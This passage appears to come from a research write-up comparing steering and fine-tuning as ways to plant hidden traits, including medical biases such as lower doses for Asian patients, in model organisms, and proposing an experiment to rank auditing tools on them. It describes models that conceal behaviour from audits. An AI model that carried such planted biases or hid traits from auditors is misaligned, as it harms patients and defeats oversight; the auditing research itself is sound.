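- **Retained ability:** it does about as well on tests of knowledge and conversation.
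- **Naturalness:** a judge model cannot tell its written reasoning from the original's, and the average change in its activations does not reveal the trait.

On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable from the original model, the models in *Pando*, which had learned to answer only yes or no, scored 0.86 for conversation and 0.47 for the naturalness of their reasoning. Retraining 80 of these models with DPO improved both scores significantly. The logit lens also became better at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose abilities recovered most.

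They found similar links in 19 organisms from *The Model Organism Lottery* and in a new set with planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients:

| Organisms | Score | Readability measured with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lottery* | General knowledge | Logit lens | +0.76 |
| *Lottery* | Conversation | Logit lens | +0.61 |
| *Lottery* | Natural reasoning | Logit lens | +0.58 |
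| Medical, race bias | Medical accuracy | Jacobian lens | +0.49 |
| Medical, gender bias | Conversation | Jacobian lens | −0.40 |

In most rows, the less damaged organisms were easier to read. Narrow training can therefore distort a test in either direction, by leaving traces that reveal the trait or by damaging the model so much that a tool misses it. Because the correlation for gender bias is negative, a builder cannot use these scores to correct a method's result. The correlations do not establish a cause, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, since the training method could affect both the scores and the readability.

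They recommend DPO over SFT because the DPO organisms kept more of their medical accuracy for all three biases. They advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to. Mixing made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, partly because the models copied the style of the added chats. These organisms also had almost no readable traces for mixing to remove. Organisms trained on thousands of documents about one subject may still need it.

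The third recommendation is to blend the trained weights W with the original weights W₀:

W′ = W₀ + q(W − W₀)

Here q = 1 gives the trained organism and q = 0 the original model. In one organism with an age bias, the rate of biased answers was about the same at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and fell below the required level only at q = 0.6 or less. Meanwhile, medical accuracy moved closer to the original model's. Blending therefore makes the strength of a trained trait adjustable, much as α does in steering, but the trait need not weaken in proportion to q.

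### Steering and training compared

| | Steering | Training |
|---|---|---|
| What the builder knows exactly | The vector, its strength and where it acts | The data, the settings and the total change in the weights |
| What the builder has to measure or infer | The behaviour and side effects | The behaviour, the side effects and which part of the change carries the trait |
| Cost | A few hundred model answers per vector, plus a search for layer and strength | For the *Lottery*'s small models, about half an hour on one GPU, or four hours on four GPUs for integrated DPO |
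| Control of dose | Direct, through α | Indirect, through more training or blending |
| Realism | The same push on every token, sometimes into unnatural states | The trait can depend on context, but narrow training can leave artificial traces |
| Type of bias | Favours methods that look for a constant direction, especially one from similar texts | Favours methods that detect the traces of a particular recipe |

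Training therefore gives a less exact answer key than steering does, though the trained model may be more realistic, depending on the recipe. Trained testbeds also have a problem similar to the circularity of steered tests, because a tool developed on organisms from one recipe may be tuned to that recipe.

### An experiment that would link them

Researchers could find out how much these biases matter by planting one trait in several ways and ranking the same methods on each version. Two studies have done parts of this experiment, but neither includes steered models. Cooney and colleagues compared lie detectors on instructed and trained models, and *The Model Organism Lottery* compares seven kinds of training and includes prompted models.

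For the invented risk-averse model, the experimenter would start from one chat model and make at least these versions:

- a hidden system prompt that urges caution
- a constant vector computed from cautious and bold prompts
- a constant vector trained on the model's choices
- fine-tuning on example answers
- fine-tuning on documents about a cautious assistant
- DPO added after the usual training, and DPO integrated into it
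- a student that learns from the answers of a DPO version

Each version needs a control made the same way but without the trait, such as a random vector or fine-tuning on neutral answers. For the prompted version, the testers should read only the tokens it shares with its control, as *Lottery* did, so that no method has access to the instruction.

The experimenter then matches the versions on how often they make safe choices, how they answer unrelated prompts, how coherent they are and how easily a reader can guess the trait from ordinary answers. Repeating the match at safe-choice rates of 45%, 60% and 80% would separate the effect of the planting method from the effect of the trait's strength, which the *Lottery* could not do.

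The methods should range from plain conversation to probes, activation oracles and model diffing, and include one that depends on how a model learns. Kane and colleagues fine-tune a small random share of a model's trainable parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour, because a model that already hides the behaviour learns to show it more readily than one that lacks it. Their method distinguished all seven *AuditBench* models that passed their screening from the original Qwen. They did not test it on steered models, so it is hard to predict how it would rank against other methods there.

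To compare two rankings of n methods, the experimenter can count the pairs of methods that both rankings put in the same order (C) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (D). Kendall's rank correlation is

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Six methods form 15 pairs. If the steered and fine-tuned versions agree on 12 of them, τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

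Whether 0.6 is good depends on how well the trained versions agree with one another. They may not agree well. In *AuditBench*, white-box tools beat plain conversation on one kind of trained model and lost to it on two others. The experimenter should therefore compare the steered rankings with that level of agreement rather than with a perfect 1:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Steered and trained versions agree as well as trained versions agree with each other | For choosing a method, a steered model is about as good a guide as one trained organism |
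| Trained versions agree with each other but not with steered ones | Steering favours the wrong methods, and testers should not use it to rank them |
| Only the vector computed from prompts disagrees with the trained versions | The source of the vector is the problem, and a trained vector may be a better plant |
| Trained versions disagree with each other too | No single way of planting can rank the methods, and a benchmark needs several |

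Testing only caution would not be enough, because the ranking could be specific to that trait. Testing twenty traits, including some that depend on context, would show whether the pattern holds and how uncertain each τ is.

The experimenter should report each method's accuracy as well as its rank. A probe could rank first on every version but have an AUROC of 0.95 on steered models and 0.60 on fine-tuned ones. The rankings would agree, but an auditor who relied on the steered result would greatly overestimate how well the probe works on fine-tuned models.
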